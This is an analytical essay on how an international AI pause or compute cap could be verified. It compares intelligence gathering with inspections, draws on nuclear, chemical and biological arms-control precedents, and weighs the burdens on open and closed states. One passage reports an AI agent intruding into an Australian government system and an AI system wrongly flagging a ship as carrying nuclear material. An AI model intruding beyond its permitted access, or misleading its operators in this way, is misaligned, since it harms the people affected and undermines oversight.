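The inspectors did better than the intelligence agencies. They had left Iraq in December 1998, so for four years the agencies had nobody there to correct them. Within four months of the inspectors' return in November 2002, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The intelligence agencies failed partly because they had to work without inspections, as they would if spying replaced inspections.

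### Data centers are visible and software is not

Intelligence services can probably find large data centers, as they did Iran's enrichment plants, and inspectors can then look inside. But analysts could also make errors like those over Iraq, because an image of a building doesn't show what it is used for. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Under a pause that allowed inference, analysts would face this ambiguity at every declared site.

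Software is more like Iran's suspected work on weapon designs, which left little to photograph. The IAEA relied heavily on documents that other governments supplied, and Iran called many of them forgeries. Scher thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programs, since only its chips and data centers have much of a physical footprint. Arnold cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which reportedly surprised senior American policymakers when it appeared in January 2025, although DeepSeek was a well-known company that published much of its research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that AI systems have no equivalent of satellites and electronic surveillance that would reveal harmful results before they happen.

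A human source or a cyber operation could obtain a company's training code. But an agency that copied the code to check it could also pass it to its own developers, whereas equipment built for inspectors could check the code while keeping it hidden from them. The target may also have planted the code, since a government that fears sabotage has a strong reason to make its progress look slower than it is.

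Relying on this kind of access would give governments a reason to keep AI companies insecure. Delaney says a supporter of MAIM might recommend that companies avoid the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what they are doing. Criminals and other governments could use the same weaknesses to steal the models, which would defeat much of the purpose of a pause.

### Why the watching would never stop

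Cold War agencies mostly watched armies and government laboratories, whereas private companies do most AI development and the chips pass through brokers and resellers. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models, with more in Europe, and many have several sites. Governments that sign a treaty can promise not to conceal things, but that promise doesn't bind a company evading its own government. Wasil and colleagues note that such a company could hide purchases behind shell companies or place a data center inside a power plant.

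A single investigation of these people would soon be out of date, because a broker who was honest at the time could later find a new customer. So agencies would have to keep sources among chip sellers, follow payments for chips and computing time, and notice when researchers changed jobs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list the professional activities of AI companies' scientists among the things to watch. Scher would also use financial records to detect chip rentals and hiring, and talk to people close to the researchers.

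To find projects that nobody yet suspects, Scher would have agencies identify the people and organizations most likely to start them. The agencies would be watching people because of their skills, even though those people had done nothing wrong. Some of the work, such as reading published papers, would be harmless, but the rest would continue for as long as the pause did.

Spying on private violators is least necessary where the local government wants to enforce the rules, because that government can send the police or demand records. Foreign agencies would still want their own sources, in case the government was protecting the violators.

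### Evidence that nobody can publish

An agency that finds a hidden cluster may be unable to prove it without exposing a spy or revealing how good its satellites are. The MIRI draft makes this worse because its technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. If Japan's intelligence service reported a secret Chinese cluster, Beijing would get the report and could start looking for the informant. Japan would probably send a vague version or tell only Washington. Scher and colleagues mention that intelligence services commonly forbid passing on shared information without the supplier's consent. Applying that rule here would protect sources but contradict the draft's promise to withhold nothing from the two powers.

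Governments have found partial ways around this. In 1993, the IAEA's board met in private to study American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, then demanded an inspection. North Korea refused and announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sharing evidence can also expose a mistake. American officials had cited documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. About a month after receiving them, the IAEA announced that they were not authentic.

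Secret evidence matters most when a government wants to use force. Article XII requires a state that attacks an AI project to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but not its evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency studies 100 suspicious sites, five of which hide a banned cluster. If it correctly identifies 80 percent of those five and wrongly accuses 10 percent of the others, it will make about 14 accusations, and only four will be right. Sending inspectors to every accused site would waste about ten visits, but sabotaging or bombing them all would hit about ten innocent data centers. Without the evidence, the public would have no way to know those attacks were mistakes.

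### Substitutes or complements?

| | National technical means | Human sources and cyber operations | Agreed inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Good at finding very large sites, poor at showing what they compute | Can reach code and plans, but sources may lie and files may be fake | Good at sites the inspectors can enter, no help with sites nobody suspects |
| **Risk of escalation** | Low, because both sides expect it | High if the target mistakes spying for the start of an attack | Low during a visit, higher after a refusal |
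| **Accountability** | Secret, though outsiders can sometimes check with commercial images | Secret, and the target usually cannot answer | Written rules, a host who is present, and a way to complain |
| **Intrusion on private people** | Low for images, high for intercepted messages | High, and it extends to colleagues and family | Moderate to high, but people know about it |

If governments relied on spying instead of inspections, private people would still be monitored. AI Frontiers proposes letting inspectors question employees about their work. This is intrusive, but employees can see who is questioning them and a lawyer can object. A researcher whose messages are read by a foreign agency will probably never find out, and domestic surveillance law may offer little protection against a foreign government. Spying mainly benefits governments, which can keep their sites closed and their own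 methods secret.

Satellites and other technical means can replace some inspections. They might make a broad search on the ground unnecessary if a cap applied only to clusters of 100,000 chips or more. But they cannot replace inspectors in finding out what known chips are doing, and a lower cap would leave more of the work to people who can enter a building or read a file. Inspectors also need intelligence to decide which suspected sites to visit. Earlier treaties combined intelligence and inspections, and *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) reports that the main examples all use a variety of inspection tools.

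Spying and inspections complement each other, but governments have to keep them separate. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, which supported Iraq's claim that the inspectors were spies. Inspectors in an AI data center would be close to code worth billions of dollars, so the host would suspect them from the start. Intelligence services can safely tell inspectors where to look, but if they also recruit the inspectors, the next government asked to accept inspections will have a good reason to refuse.

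## How much inspection have states accepted in earlier arms control?

Governments have let foreign inspectors into missile bases, nuclear plants and chemical factories, usually after years of argument and on narrow terms. They have also abandoned whole parts of a treaty to keep inspectors out.

### Three visits or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear test explosions. Seismometers could detect underground tests but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960 it suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union countered with three, according to a chronology in TIME. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

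The two sides then moved closer on the number of inspections. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) put the American request at eight to ten visits and offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site. By February 1963 Washington was asking for seven, and Moscow was again willing to consider two or three. In April the Western powers reportedly proposed a fixed total, believed to be 30 visits over seven years (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). In July Khrushchev refused all inspection. He compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon, according to Kimball and Boese in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

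Ten days later the negotiators agreed on a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where no inspectors were needed, but did not cover underground tests. The nuclear powers kept testing underground for three more decades, and Kimball and Boese add that the end of visible explosions weakened public pressure for a full ban.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws a lesson for AI from the two numbers, which were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept rather than seismologists' calculations. Negotiators on a compute cap could escape a similar deadlock in a similar way, by limiting the cap to data centers large enough for satellites to find. Developers might then move to smaller sites, as the weapons laboratories moved their tests underground.

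### Thirty Soviet inspectors in Utah

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Many were on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of, so the treaty needed inspections. The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) recounts how American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would see too much.

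The final INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each station 30 monitors permanently outside one missile factory in the other's territory. In Utah, the Soviet monitors checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. The Americans did the same at Votkinsk, a Soviet town previously closed to foreigners. The American monitors could not enter the factory, which also made permitted missiles. American engineers had devised a sensor to show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

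Under the INF Treaty, each side could also make short-notice visits to listed sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the quota as 20 a year for three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for five more, or 185 in all. American inspectors carried out 452 inspections, including other kinds of visit, and escorted 270 foreign teams, according to an undated Federation of American Scientists page. Countries that hosted the missiles also had to consent (*Implementing the INF-Treaty*). Taiwan and the Netherlands might likewise have to consent to inspections of the chip supply chain.

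START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that the yearly inspection quotas in the INF Treaty, START I and New START ranged from 10 to 28. At those rates, START I would have allowed between 150 and 420 inspections under the quota over its fifteen years. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on an opened missile through a soft cover that hid their design. None of the three treaties let inspectors search for secret missile sites, so both governments relied on satellites and spies to find them.

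This record is good but not perfect. Baker knows of only one accusation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties. The United States made it against Russia 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, and it led to the American withdrawal from that treaty. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the inspections. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine.

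Gate monitoring would work well at a chip factory, because the chips have to leave by truck and inspectors can count them without seeing how the factory works. It would do much less at a data center, because a trained model can be sent out over a network or carried out on a pocket-sized drive.

### Seals, cameras and the failure in Iraq

The IAEA runs by far the largest inspection system. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to declare all their nuclear material and let the agency check it. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. About 275 inspectors regularly make these visits, and in 2021 they checked some 27,900 seals, according to an IAEA publication on safeguards. Baker puts the agency's 2022 verification budget at about $150 million, not much more than the minimum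 cost of a single 10²⁶ FLOP training run at 2024 cloud prices.

Most of the work in nuclear safeguards is bookkeeping. Operators report how much uranium and plutonium they hold, and inspectors count containers, weigh them and take samples. Seals and cameras reduce the number of visits because nobody has to recount a container that has stayed shut. About 700 facilities are large enough to need more thorough checks, and most of them have a complete inventory once a year. At a big plant, the inventory can take ten inspectors one or two weeks, and it usually requires a shutdown.

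The IAEA sets the interval between inspections by estimating how quickly someone could turn the nuclear material into a weapon. The interval is usually one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Under the same rule, quarterly inspections would be enough for a site with 10,000 H100s if the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, because the chips would need months to reach it. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, the chips could reach it in about a day, so the site would need continuous monitoring, which goes well beyond ordinary nuclear practice.

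The original safeguards agreements focused on declared facilities, which left a serious gap. Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb before the 1991 Gulf War, and did some of the work in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. It requires more reporting, cuts the notice for some inspections from 24 hours to two, and lets the agency ask to visit almost any location in the country.

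Even this access has limits. At a place the state has not declared, inspectors may at first only take environmental samples, for instance by wiping a surface with a cloth to pick up uranium particles. They may look around and use other instruments only if the samples leave the question open. A government that cannot admit them must try to satisfy them at a neighboring location instead. These samples can expose secret enrichment while revealing almost nothing else about the building, but inspectors have no comparable test for illegal AI training.

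Baker finds no known case of a state building a secret plant to make nuclear fuel or bomb material while under an Additional Protocol, although the IAEA did detect undeclared nuclear activities in Iran. This record is encouraging, but few states have tried to cheat under the protocol, so it has rarely been tested. The IAEA is also slow to conclude that a state has nothing undeclared. In 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force for undeclared material and activities.

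### Chemical plants and fermenters

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, private companies accept international inspections of plants that make or use certain chemicals, including many plants with no connection to weapons. Inspectors make more than 200 such visits in a normal year. Companies can protect trade secrets by covering equipment and putting papers away, and in the United States an owner can insist on a warrant.

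The convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No government has ever requested one. The United States has accused Russia of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons program but has not asked for a challenge inspection there. The threat of an inspection may be enough to deter some cheating. But a government that formally accuses another by requesting one risks retaliation, and embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing.

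The MIRI draft's version of the procedure is even harder to use, so its 20 challenge inspections a year could easily become none. The IAEA visits suspicious sites far more often under the Additional Protocol, which Baker attributes to such visits being much easier to request politically. The agency's own staff can ask for access to settle a question, without a rival state having to accuse anyone. An AI agreement could likewise make some short-notice visits routine.

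Governments agreed to ban biological weapons but did not agree to inspections. Talks on a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls among the causes, and thinks the technology made these disputes harder to settle. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector checking what it produces may see valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

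Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how overlap between civilian and military uses affects cooperation. In Daley's summary of their work, cooperation depends on how easily inspectors can distinguish the military use and how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry. Both factors favor agreements on missile silos and hinder agreements on biotechnology. Daley places AI computing between the two. A large cluster is as conspicuous as heavy industry, but the same machines may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the military.

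### When proof reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation for this uneven record. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer to limit them, and with enough access each could verify that the other was complying. But access good enough to prove compliance may also show a rival how to win a war.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, k the cost of trying and G the gain from success. S is the most that the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. If we ignore the discount on future gains, the first state will keep the deal when

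[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the new weapon becomes obvious or because the watcher detects the effort in time. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose S is 40, G is 100 and k is 1. If cheating has a 10 percent chance of success per period, the watcher needs a 14 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 30 percent, the watcher needs about a 61 percent chance of detection. Monitoring therefore has to be much better when the forbidden item is quick to make.

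In the model, monitoring also has an upper limit. Beyond some level of access, the watcher learns so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If it reaches that point at a detection rate of 40 percent, a deal is possible in the slow case but not in the fast one, however much both sides want it.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them, and the great powers agreed to limit them without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain objected, partly because inspectors would have discovered its thin stocks of war material, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Half a century later, Soviet leaders accepted the INF inspections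 after deciding that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals to risk an agreement with intensive verification. If so, good inspection technology might go unused for years until the politics changed.

### Secrets inside a data center

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safest where civilian firms own the sites and few military secrets are kept nearby. Many commercial data centers fit that description, but those that also run intelligence work do not. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, and an AI agreement might similarly have to exclude data centers used for intelligence work.

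Two features of AI make the problem worse. A large cluster can break a low limit within hours or days, so monitoring has to be very good. An inspector at an AI company might also learn how to build a better model, which is what the two countries are competing over, whereas the risk at a missile base is that the inspector learns how to attack the missiles. Daley notes that even checking whether a run stayed below a threshold could reveal how fast a country can mobilize its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

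Better sensors are of limited help because AI systems that can spot an illegal run in monitoring data can also deduce other things, such as the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A rival could store the data and reanalyze it years later with better models. Daley fears a vicious circle in which governments restrict access to prevent these deductions, the restrictions increase doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand even more access.

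Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what was collected, kept and passed on. The sensor at Votkinsk and the covers on New START warheads did this for missiles. Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown it can be done for frontier computing against a hostile state. Even a perfect filter would not limit what spies learn elsewhere.

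Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the interwar powers had a cruder solution available. They could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that inspectors would not have had to distinguish trucks from military vehicles. Switching off all AI chips would follow the same logic, but would also end everything useful the chips do.

### Are chips like uranium?

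Baker directly compares advanced chips with uranium. Both have peaceful uses, both involve companies as well as governments, and inspectors can keep accounts of both. The supply of chips is more concentrated. The table shows where the comparison holds and where it fails.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Supply** | Mines and processing plants in many countries | A few advanced factories |
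| **Telltale signs** | Radiation, and particles around enrichment plants | Heat and power use, which ordinary computing also produces |
| **What a measurement shows** | Whether the material could go into a bomb | How many chips there are, but not what they compute |
| **Amount that matters** | Roughly constant: the IAEA allows 8 kilograms of plutonium per bomb | Falls as training methods improve |
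| **Owners** | Governments and energy companies | Mostly private technology companies |
| **Useful life** | Thousands of years for plutonium | A few years |

Because chips wear out, inspectors would have to update their register constantly, but a hidden stock would not keep its value as plutonium does.

Commercial importance is a more serious difference. Baker estimates that nuclear energy sales make up about 0.4 percent of the world economy, while many industries already depend on AI chips. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability. This is a strong objection to limits on AI as a whole, but a weaker one to limits on chips, which inspectors can count. A cap on chips would still cost the economy far more than nuclear safeguards do.

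Companies would also worry about competitors. When governments negotiated the nuclear treaty, states without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. The IAEA also reported in 1998 that there had been no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. But the IAEA reports to many governments and has no reactor business of its own, whereas under the MIRI draft everything would go to the two leading AI powers.

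Baker, who did the study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, expects inspections of AI chips to cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. This depends on inspectors checking only a sample of the chips. If M out of N chips are missing or altered, inspectors must check about log(1 − p)/log(1 − M/N) chips to have a probability p of finding at least one that is missing or altered. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a diversion of 10,000 chips from the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted, they would need to check only about 4,650, far fewer than the number of seals the IAEA checks in a year. But under the MIRI draft, an undeclared cluster of just 17 chips is a violation, and inspectors would have to check more than 2.5 million chips to have the same chance of catching a diversion that small.

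The nuclear precedent therefore supports a high cap much better than a low one. Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI development that uses thousands of specialized chips, but only if engineers develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments start with a limited system that they can strengthen later.

Nuclear safeguards expanded gradually. In the early 1960s they covered only research reactors, and governments would have regarded surprise visits as an unacceptable breach of sovereignty. The International Atomic Energy Agency approved the Additional Protocol more than three decades later, and many states still have not adopted it because each has to ratify it separately. Changes that needed only a majority vote, such as new inspection equipment, came much faster. An AI agreement could avoid some of these delays by giving inspectors the power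 to adopt new methods from the start.

Verification for AI would also have to be developed faster. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades preparing the verification system for a full nuclear test ban, and suggests that American and Chinese experts begin short rounds of testing before any treaty talks. Nuclear inspectors got their strongest powers only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. If governments wait for a similar scare in AI, they may learn of it only after someone has trained and copied the model.

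## Would verification burden open societies more than closed ones?

The same inspection rules can burden two countries very differently. Many critics of AI arms control expect the burden to be heavier for open societies, and they usually cite one of three differences, though not all of these favor closed states. Rivals already learn a great deal about an open country from its newspapers, company filings and courts. A closed state can silence its staff and divert chips more easily. An open state has to respect warrants, property and free speech when it enforces a treaty at home.

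### Open Skies

In the classic case, described in Boulden's *Open Skies*, President Eisenhower proposed at a summit on 21 July 1955 that American and Soviet aircraft fly over each other's territory to inspect nuclear facilities and launchpads. Nikita Khrushchev refused, continuing what the U.S. State Department calls an established policy of rejecting international inspections in any form.

Eisenhower's Open Skies plan would have given the United States and the Soviet Union the same right to photograph each other from the air. But Soviet officials could already buy American maps and newspapers, so they would have learned fairly little from the flights, while American officials knew much less about Soviet bases. Khrushchev called the plan an "espionage plot". According to *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*, the Soviet Union was also far behind the United States while Khrushchev was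 claiming to have numerous intercontinental missiles, and aerial photographs would have exposed the bluff. Eisenhower reportedly said later that he had known the Soviets would never accept the plan, and had expected their refusal to make them look like the main obstacle to arms control.

The refusal did not keep American cameras out. U-2 spy planes began crossing Soviet territory in 1956, and a Soviet rocket unit shot one down in May 1960. Khrushchev (1960), in *Summit Conference Statement, May 16,1960*, protested that it had come on "a definite espionage mission". Washington had at first described it as a weather plane, so the more open government was the one caught lying. The Soviet position also changed in time. Thirty American inspectors eventually lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recall in *How Should We "Inspect"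 Artificial Intelligence?*

### What a rival can learn without inspectors

An October 2026 program on Chinese state television shows how much outsiders can learn from an open press without stealing anything. The transcript, Lu (2026), *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？*, retells a CNN report that an AI system had led American forces to prepare to board a merchant ship by wrongly indicating that the ship was carrying nuclear material. It also covers a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government system.

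Chinese AI developers are in some ways more open than their American competitors, even though China is the more closed society. When Scher and colleagues estimated the technical staff of the leading AI developers, they counted 199 authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, 177 contributors to Qwen3 and 168 authors on the Kimi K2 paper, all Chinese models. Anthropic and xAI had published too little for them to count. Chinese developers also let anyone download many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. An American inspector in China might therefore learn less about AI methods than a Chinese inspector in California would.

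AI Frontiers argues that this would matter little, because company secrets already leak through job changes, published research, bribery and hacking. That is partly right, but the same proposal would give inspectors read-only access to a company's communications, work logs and code. An inspector who can read all of a company's code every day learns much more than a spy who steals some of it.

### Hiding a project and silencing its staff

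The Soviet biological weapons program is the best evidence that a closed state can hide a large treaty violation. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then employed tens of thousands of people in secret laboratories. Western governments suspected this but understood the program's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

If 500 people know about a secret AI cluster and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is about 92 percent. If fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 0.05 percent, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 22 percent. China's Counter-Espionage Law, which Beijing broadened in 2023, covers passing on data that bears on national security even if nobody has formally classified it. An engineer who told a foreign inspector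 about an undeclared cluster could therefore face a spying charge, unless China changed the law to fit the treaty. An American company's employee can resign and immediately post the reasons online.

An American employee with a security clearance cannot legally disclose classified work. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, yet most Americans learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Japan. The difference in openness between the United States and a closed society is therefore large for private companies but smaller for secret government projects, which would worry a rival most.

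### Who has to obey the law

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American courts would make American companies comply with an AI treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down. They cite Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet nuclear arms control as parallels, but offer no direct evidence of what China would do under an AI treaty. Vice President JD Vance raised the same worry in an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, where he did not know whether the United States would pause, partly because China might not.

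The legal difference has two opposing effects. One is that enforcement would be slower and more expensive in the United States. Private companies own most of the large American data centers, so the government might need warrants to enter and might owe compensation for moving chips. A company could go to court and miss the MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline for admitting inspectors, and Beijing might take the delay for concealment. Companies can also oppose the treaty before it is adopted. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts.

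China could move faster than the United States because Beijing can give orders to all the owners of its large data centers, whether they are private technology companies, state-owned telecom carriers or ventures backed by local governments. But Beijing could order a carrier to hide some of its chips as easily as to hand them over, so foreigners would want more proof. American compliance is easier to believe because US courts can rule against the government. Neither China's advantage in speed nor America's in credibility has been studied much. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical limits do, and that their analysis leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's policing.

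### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Chinese officials readily discuss AI risk but hardly ever mention foreign inspectors. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of hopeful statements compiled by an institute that wants a treaty, quotes President Xi Jinping calling in 2026 for laws, "technological monitoring" and early warning to prevent loss of control. According to *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义* (Shao and Wu, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September, after American executives had called for a slowdown, that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution alone. He wanted all countries to take part, with the United Nations as the main channel, but did not mention inspections.

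Outside analysts expect sovereignty to be the main obstacle. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), called AI a "core sovereignty capability" and said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Many in China see American policy as containment. The introduction to an interview published by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) describes a campaign, begun under the first Trump administration, to contain China's high-technology industries. Someone who believes that could see a register that gives Washington the serial numbers of Chinese chips as a tool for tightening export controls.

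Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing have been more specific. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and that a safety pledge no outsider can check does little to reassure Washington. Dong proposes verification that is "continuous, independent and jointly designed", using cryptography to prove what a model did without revealing its weights. This would cover tests and records of AI models, and Dong does not endorse a pause. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026) argues that regular talks could build technical confidence without ending the rivalry. Sun Chenghao of CISS, Tsinghua's security studies center, is more doubtful and considers key strategic capabilities too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term.

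Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and concludes that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing. These scholars do not make Chinese policy, so their work is evidence that the Chinese government permits research on verification, but not that it would let American inspectors into a data center.

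### States without a seat on the Council

An open country that is neither the United States nor China could be worst off. Under the MIRI draft, the Netherlands would have to admit American and Chinese inspectors but would have no vote on the Executive Council. If it stayed out, members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips, and Article XII allows force against dangerous projects in any country.

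The draft offers small compensations. Only Council members pay for the regular budget, and every party has a representative in the division that interprets the research limits. Scher and colleagues also expect the Council may admit states with particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands could bargain for a seat because ASML is Dutch, and Daley notes that any real regime would depend on the states that host chips and cloud services. A country with a few ordinary data centers would have much less leverage.

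A two-member council is also hard to reconcile with Guo's call for every country to take part, although Beijing has agreed to bilateral AI talks with Washington. The companion treaty to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a 15-seat council, which is closer to China's stated position. But the treaty would let eight other governments send inspectors into China, which Beijing might like even less.

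### Equal visits, asylum and neutral inspectors

An equal quota of visits would give inspectors more assurance about some countries than others. Suppose they have a list of 100 suspicious sites in the United States and another 100 in China, with one hidden cluster on each list. Reliable public records might shorten the American list to about 11, few enough for the MIRI draft's 20 visits a year. If outsiders can't trust the Chinese records, all 100 Chinese sites remain. To be equally sure of both countries, inspectors would need about nine times as many visits in China, which Beijing would very probably call discrimination. In a small country, 20 visits a year would let them see nearly every data center.

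Asylum is most useful to people in closed states, because an American employee can usually go to a newspaper, a court or Congress without leaving the country. For the same reason, Beijing may see it as a recruitment scheme. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite will not ease that suspicion, since they include a 1949 law that lets the United States admit up to 100 defectors and their families each year for intelligence purposes. Protecting individuals against their own government also fits badly with the Chinese approach to AI governance. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) describes that approach as emphasizing sovereignty and cooperation between states and paying little attention to anyone other than states.

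Neutral inspectors would ease the fear of espionage, provided the technical body did not pass everything they found to the two powers. But they would not make a closed country easier to inspect. The 1953 Korean armistice sent teams from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia to ports in the North and the South to check that neither side was bringing in extra weapons. The American-led command complained that the Polish and Czechoslovak members obstructed inspections in the North while the South remained open, and in 1956 it made the teams leave the South. By then its own forces were eager to bring in newer weapons, so the complaint also served its interests.

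### Lighter rules for sensitive sites

Article VII of the MIRI draft allows for less intrusive monitoring where national security is at stake. The technical body could choose methods based on how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is. A military site might get more automated monitoring, fewer visits by foreigners and stricter security rules for inspectors. Scher and colleagues think this would make the agreement more acceptable to armed forces and intelligence agencies, some of which may not want any monitoring. They concede that different rules could damage the agreement if governments saw them as unfair.

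Governments would have good reason to object to lighter access at military sites. The United States and China, as the Council's two members, can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could block closer monitoring of its own bases, while France could not. Lighter access would also weaken monitoring where a state project would most likely hide. By the draft's calculations, a military site with 500 H100s could cross the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same site would need more than six years to reach the limit, so a few automatic sensors might be enough to monitor it.

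Governments could narrow the blind spot by allowing lighter access only at sites with few AI chips. They could also keep AI chips in separate buildings from other computers, as Article V encourages, so that inspectors checking the chips would not see unrelated secrets. Moving equipment would be inconvenient, and some military systems need AI chips and other computers together. AI inside weapons would be even harder to check, and *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to regulating it in detail. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

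### What better design could change

Verification design can do the most to reduce the imbalance in what inspections themselves reveal. If both countries help to build the equipment, and it reports only whether a site complied, neither has to give up much more information than the other. Design can also reduce the legal imbalance somewhat. Before the treaty took effect, the United States could pass laws setting out how inspectors would get a warrant within a day and what compensation owners would receive for their chips. China could exempt reports to inspectors from its espionage law, though foreigners would have to trust it to honor the exemption.

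Closed states lack a free press and their engineers are more afraid to talk, and sensors and quotas can't change that. A closed state would therefore have to admit more inspectors to be believed as readily as an open one, and it would lose more secrecy by admitting them, as Khrushchev understood in 1955. An open state would face more lawsuits, lobbying and expense at home. Dodge and Hochberg are right that a treaty without strong inspection would favor the country that finds it easier to cheat. Strong inspection would shift much of the burden to that country, which is a good reason to expect it to refuse.

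## What would enforcement cost in civil liberties?

American companies and researchers who sued to stop inspections would rely on the Constitution, which a treaty cannot override. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court refused to let an agreement with Britain take away an American civilian's right to a jury trial. If the United States joined the MIRI draft, inspectors there would have to follow the constitutional rules on searches, speech and property.

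### Inspecting a data center

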